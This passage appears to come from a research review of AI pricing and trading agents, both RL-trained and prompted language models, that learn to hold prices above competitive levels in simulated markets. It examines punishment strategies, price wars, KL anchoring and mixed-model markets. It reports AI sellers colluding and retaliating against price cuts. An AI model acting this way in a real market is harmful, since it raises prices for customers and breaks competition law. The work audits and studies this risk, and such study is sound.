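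Many results are close because, when the rival copies a price cut, the first firm gains about as much in one round as it loses in the next. Starting from a price of 2.00, a 10% cut earns an extra 0.395 of a round's competitive profit. If the rival copies it and the first firm goes back to 2.00, the first firm loses 0.434 in the next round. When both keep copying each other, the low price passes back and forth, and the gains and losses alternate. The cut then loses money over an infinite horizon only if the discount factor is above 0.91. An auditor's verdict on such a pair can therefore depend on how many rounds are counted. At a discount factor of 0.95, the cut loses 0.18 over an infinite horizon but gains 0.20 over nine rounds, because the ninth round is one in which the first firm gains.

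Price cuts of up to 5% were generally profitable against the GRPO-trained pairs, while cuts of 20% lost money. The high prices are therefore not an equilibrium, and a firm free to keep learning could find a profitable deviation. Because 2.00 is above the monopoly price, a small cut that both firms adopt can even raise their joint profit.

Tran and Yu trained one enforcing policy against itself for another 50 iterations, but this did not strengthen the enforcement. Every sampled reply earned the same reward, so GRPO had nothing to reinforce, and only the entropy bonus still changed the policy. Prices stayed at 2.00, but the copies' response to a price cut ended sooner, and a 10% cut became slightly profitable.

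### A trading habit that looks like a cartel

Tran and Yu also trained models to trade an asset whose value both traders learn privately each round. A trader earns more by ordering more, but total orders move the price against everyone, so a cartel would order less than two competitors. Random orders from uninformed traders hide the informed ones. More of this noise makes the market "deeper", which lets an informed trader order more without moving the price too much.

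In a deep market, competitors would order 1.41 times the asset's value and a cartel would order 1.06 times. After self-play, Qwen3-0.6B ordered exactly the value printed in its prompt. The two traders' profits were as high as a cartel's, but neither reacted when the other ordered more, and the policy placed the same order when it traded alone. In a separate run, the model learned the same rule in a market half as deep. Competitors there would order only 0.71 times the value, so the rule looked like unusually fierce competition.

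### The price war that training missed

If the model answered a cheat with a *price war*, meaning a price at least 0.1 below both the cheater's price and the competitive price, the cheater stopped cheating for ten rounds. A price war cost the model about a quarter of a round's competitive profit, but a policy that answered every cheat with one would have earned 5% more over an episode than a policy that matched the cheater's price.

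None of the nine policies learned this. Each tried the war only 5 to 23 times in about 40,000 replies to a cheat. Early in an episode, a single war would have earned more than matching, by about one round's competitive profit, so the delay before the benefit arrived was not the obstacle. PPO also failed to learn it, although PPO can still learn when all the replies in a group agree. Tabular Q-learners, which try every price at random, learned it in 49 of 50 runs with 30 times as much experience, but in only one of 50 with a budget close to GRPO's.

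Whether a model learns a strategy depends on how often it tries that strategy at some point during training, and the starting model's behavior is only a rough guide to that. The untrained model matched a cheat in 0.1% of its answers and started a war in 0.2%, yet it eventually learned to match, so training did not simply amplify the strategy that was more common at the start. Matching became common during training. Once the model's price had come down near its rival's, it could match a cut by copying a number from the prompt, and it benefited in the very next round. Starting a war required a number that appeared nowhere in the prompt.

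To check whether rarity was the cause, Tran and Yu replaced one in ten of a policy's answers to a cheat with a war and updated the policy as if it had chosen the war itself. All four policies trained this way learned to start wars, and by the end they did so in 30–58% of their own answers. A policy that fought the same wars but got no credit for them did not learn to start them.

What the policies learned from forced price wars transferred poorly to play against their own copies. They had practised against a rival that cut from the monopoly price of 1.93, but two copies settle at 2.00. Three of the four policies started price wars only in situations like those in training, such as after a cut from 1.93 or early in an episode. At 2.00, their copies matched a 10% cut once and then stopped responding, so the cut was profitable. Only one of the four pairs enforced high prices, compared with four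 of nine without forced wars. With fewer forced wars, three in a hundred, one pair undercut each other until both usually charged nothing.

### What a KL anchor might change

These runs had no KL penalty and no reference model, and GRPO's clipping never took effect because each batch was used for only one update. The only regularizer was an entropy bonus of 0.01, which favours randomness rather than similarity to the base model. The experiments therefore test what learners discover without an anchor, and the rest of this subsection is prediction.

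An anchor to the untrained model should first of all preserve its absurdly high prices. Suppose that the base model charges 1.50 in 1% of rounds and 7.40 in the rest, that no other prices are possible, and that the firms don't react to each other's past prices. Two anchored copies would then charge 1.50 this often at equilibrium, with β measured on the scale of the game's profits, where the competitive profit is 0.22:

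| β | Rounds at the low price |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 8% |
| 0.1 | 31% |
| 0.04 | 87% |
| 0.02 | 99.9% |

With a strong anchor, the sellers would charge far more than a cartel would and barely make a profit. This is inherited restraint, as the term is used in the earlier theory, and it doesn't depend on punishment.

The same anchor should make punishment harder to learn, because the untrained model does not respond to its rival's price cuts. The size of this effect depends on how often the untrained model would match a cut when given the price histories that a trained agent produces, which Tran and Yu did not measure. A reference like GPT-5.2, which already matches cuts when prompted, should instead help preserve retaliation.

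An anchor might help training find the price war by keeping it from becoming even rarer, since training reduced its frequency from 0.2% to between 0.01% and 0.06%. But keeping it at 0.2% would produce only about 80 wars in 40,000 answers, and in the runs with three forced wars per hundred answers, the policy needed about 450 wars to learn it. Llama-3.2-1B would be a better candidate, since it starts wars 1.5% of the time before training, which would give about 600. Even that may not be enough, because in a variant with a cheaper war, a fivefold entropy bonus raised the share of wars to 1.9% and the policy still didn't adopt it.

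The placement of the KL penalty should also matter. If every reply in a group is identical, a penalty subtracted from the reward is the same for each reply, so GRPO cancels it along with the rest of the reward. GRPO usually puts the penalty in the loss instead, where it would keep pulling the policy back toward the reference and could restore some variety. Repeating the cheater runs with each placement at several values of β, then auditing the copies, would test all of these predictions.

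### Would a firm choose to deploy a colluding agent?

Even if training can produce colluding agents, a firm might prefer one that exploits them. Luo and colleagues study this choice as a game. They trained 500 pairs of Q-learning sellers and sorted the policies by how much they earned with their training partner and against the most damaging opponent. In the game, each firm picks a type of policy and how fast it keeps learning after deployment. They simulated markets between firms making these choices and computed the game's Nash equilibria. Each market lasted 10,000 rounds, or about three months if prices change every 15 minutes.

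When both firms had the same costs, prices stayed high. In one equilibrium, both firms chose policies that had cooperated in training but were easy to exploit, and protected themselves by learning fast. Their profits were about 70% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. In a second equilibrium, where firms randomized among policies, the figure was about 50%. Pairs that had trained together exceeded 80%, so some of the collusion in earlier experiments may have occurred because sellers were tested against the partner they had trained with.

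Unequal costs changed the result. When one firm's cost was 0.8 and the other's was 1.0, the lower-cost firm chose competitive policies and high prices did not last. Calvano and colleagues had found substantial collusion with an even larger cost gap, but their sellers had to use identical learning settings. Letting each firm choose its own settings removed much of the collusion.

Luo and colleagues measure collusion by profit. Their pretrained pairs showed no credible threats, meaning punishments that a seller would benefit from carrying out once its rival had cheated. Some of their "collusive" equilibria might therefore fail Tran and Yu's audit.

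They also tested prompted language models over 50 rounds, varying the strategy advice and the record of earlier play in the prompt. Without either, a model's profits averaged 11% of the way to the monopoly level across the possible opponents. The average rose to 37% when the prompt included a record of play against tit-for-tat and advice to predict the opponent and respond to it, and this combination was an equilibrium choice. A KL anchor would do little to prevent such effects, because the reference model receives the same prompt and its behaviour can also shift with the history.

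### Identical and different sellers

If agents collude because they think alike, markets with several different models should be safer. *Who Leads and Who Collects* tested this with four prompted sellers, using inexpensive models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek in every combination of four alike, two and two, or one of each. The index below is 0 at competitive profits and 1 at monopoly profits:

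| Sellers | Profit index | Average index of the same models in markets of their own |
|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 0.79 | – |
| Four Gemini | 0.72 | – |
| Four DeepSeek | 0.24 | – |
| Four GPT | −0.15 | – |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 0.73 | 0.48 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 0.40 |

The GPT sellers' negative index doesn't indicate competition. Their prices drifted above the monopoly level until customers stopped buying.

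Overall, mixed markets were not significantly less profitable than uniform ones. Which models took part mattered more than how many there were. Gemini always opened at 3.00, settled at high prices, and raised its partners' prices too. Only the market with one of each model was clearly less collusive. The differences for individual two-and-two combinations are too uncertain to rely on.

Little of this looks like enforcement. Once prices had settled, Gemini sellers responded to a new undercut by lowering their own price only 22% of the time, and Claude sellers 18%. In the mixed market with DeepSeek, Gemini kept its price about six cents higher even though DeepSeek earned the larger profit. One would expect this from habits formed in the opening rounds, and a firm anchored to such a model would inherit both the habit and the lost profit.

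*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* found larger effects from differences in sellers' goals and information. Two identical sellers with long-term profit goals charged 22% above the competitive price. The markup fell to 10% when one seller's goal was current profit alone, and to 7% when one had no access to its rival's past prices. It was still 21% when a 32-billion-parameter model was paired with a 14-billion-parameter one, though prices took more than twice as long to settle. So using different models may do little to protect customers if firms give those models the same goals and data.

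The paper also reports that adding identical sellers breaks up collusion. The average price rose from 1.80 with two sellers to 2.00 with three, then fell to 1.63 with four and 1.51 with five. The paper puts the markups at 11% for four sellers and 3% for five, but it measures them against 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. The competitive price is lower with more sellers, about 1.33 for four and 1.31 for five, so the correct markups are 23% and 15%.

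All of these comparisons use prompted models. The closest evidence from trained models comes from a market in which Tran and Yu paired a cheater-trained policy with a tit-for-tat-trained one, both from the same base model. Both firms charged 2.00. When the tit-for-tat-trained firm cut its price, the other matched the cut and made it unprofitable, but when the cheater-trained firm cut its price, its rival did not respond. The shared base model gave the firms the same price but different strategies, and only the tit-for-tat-trained firm had a reason to stay at 2.00.
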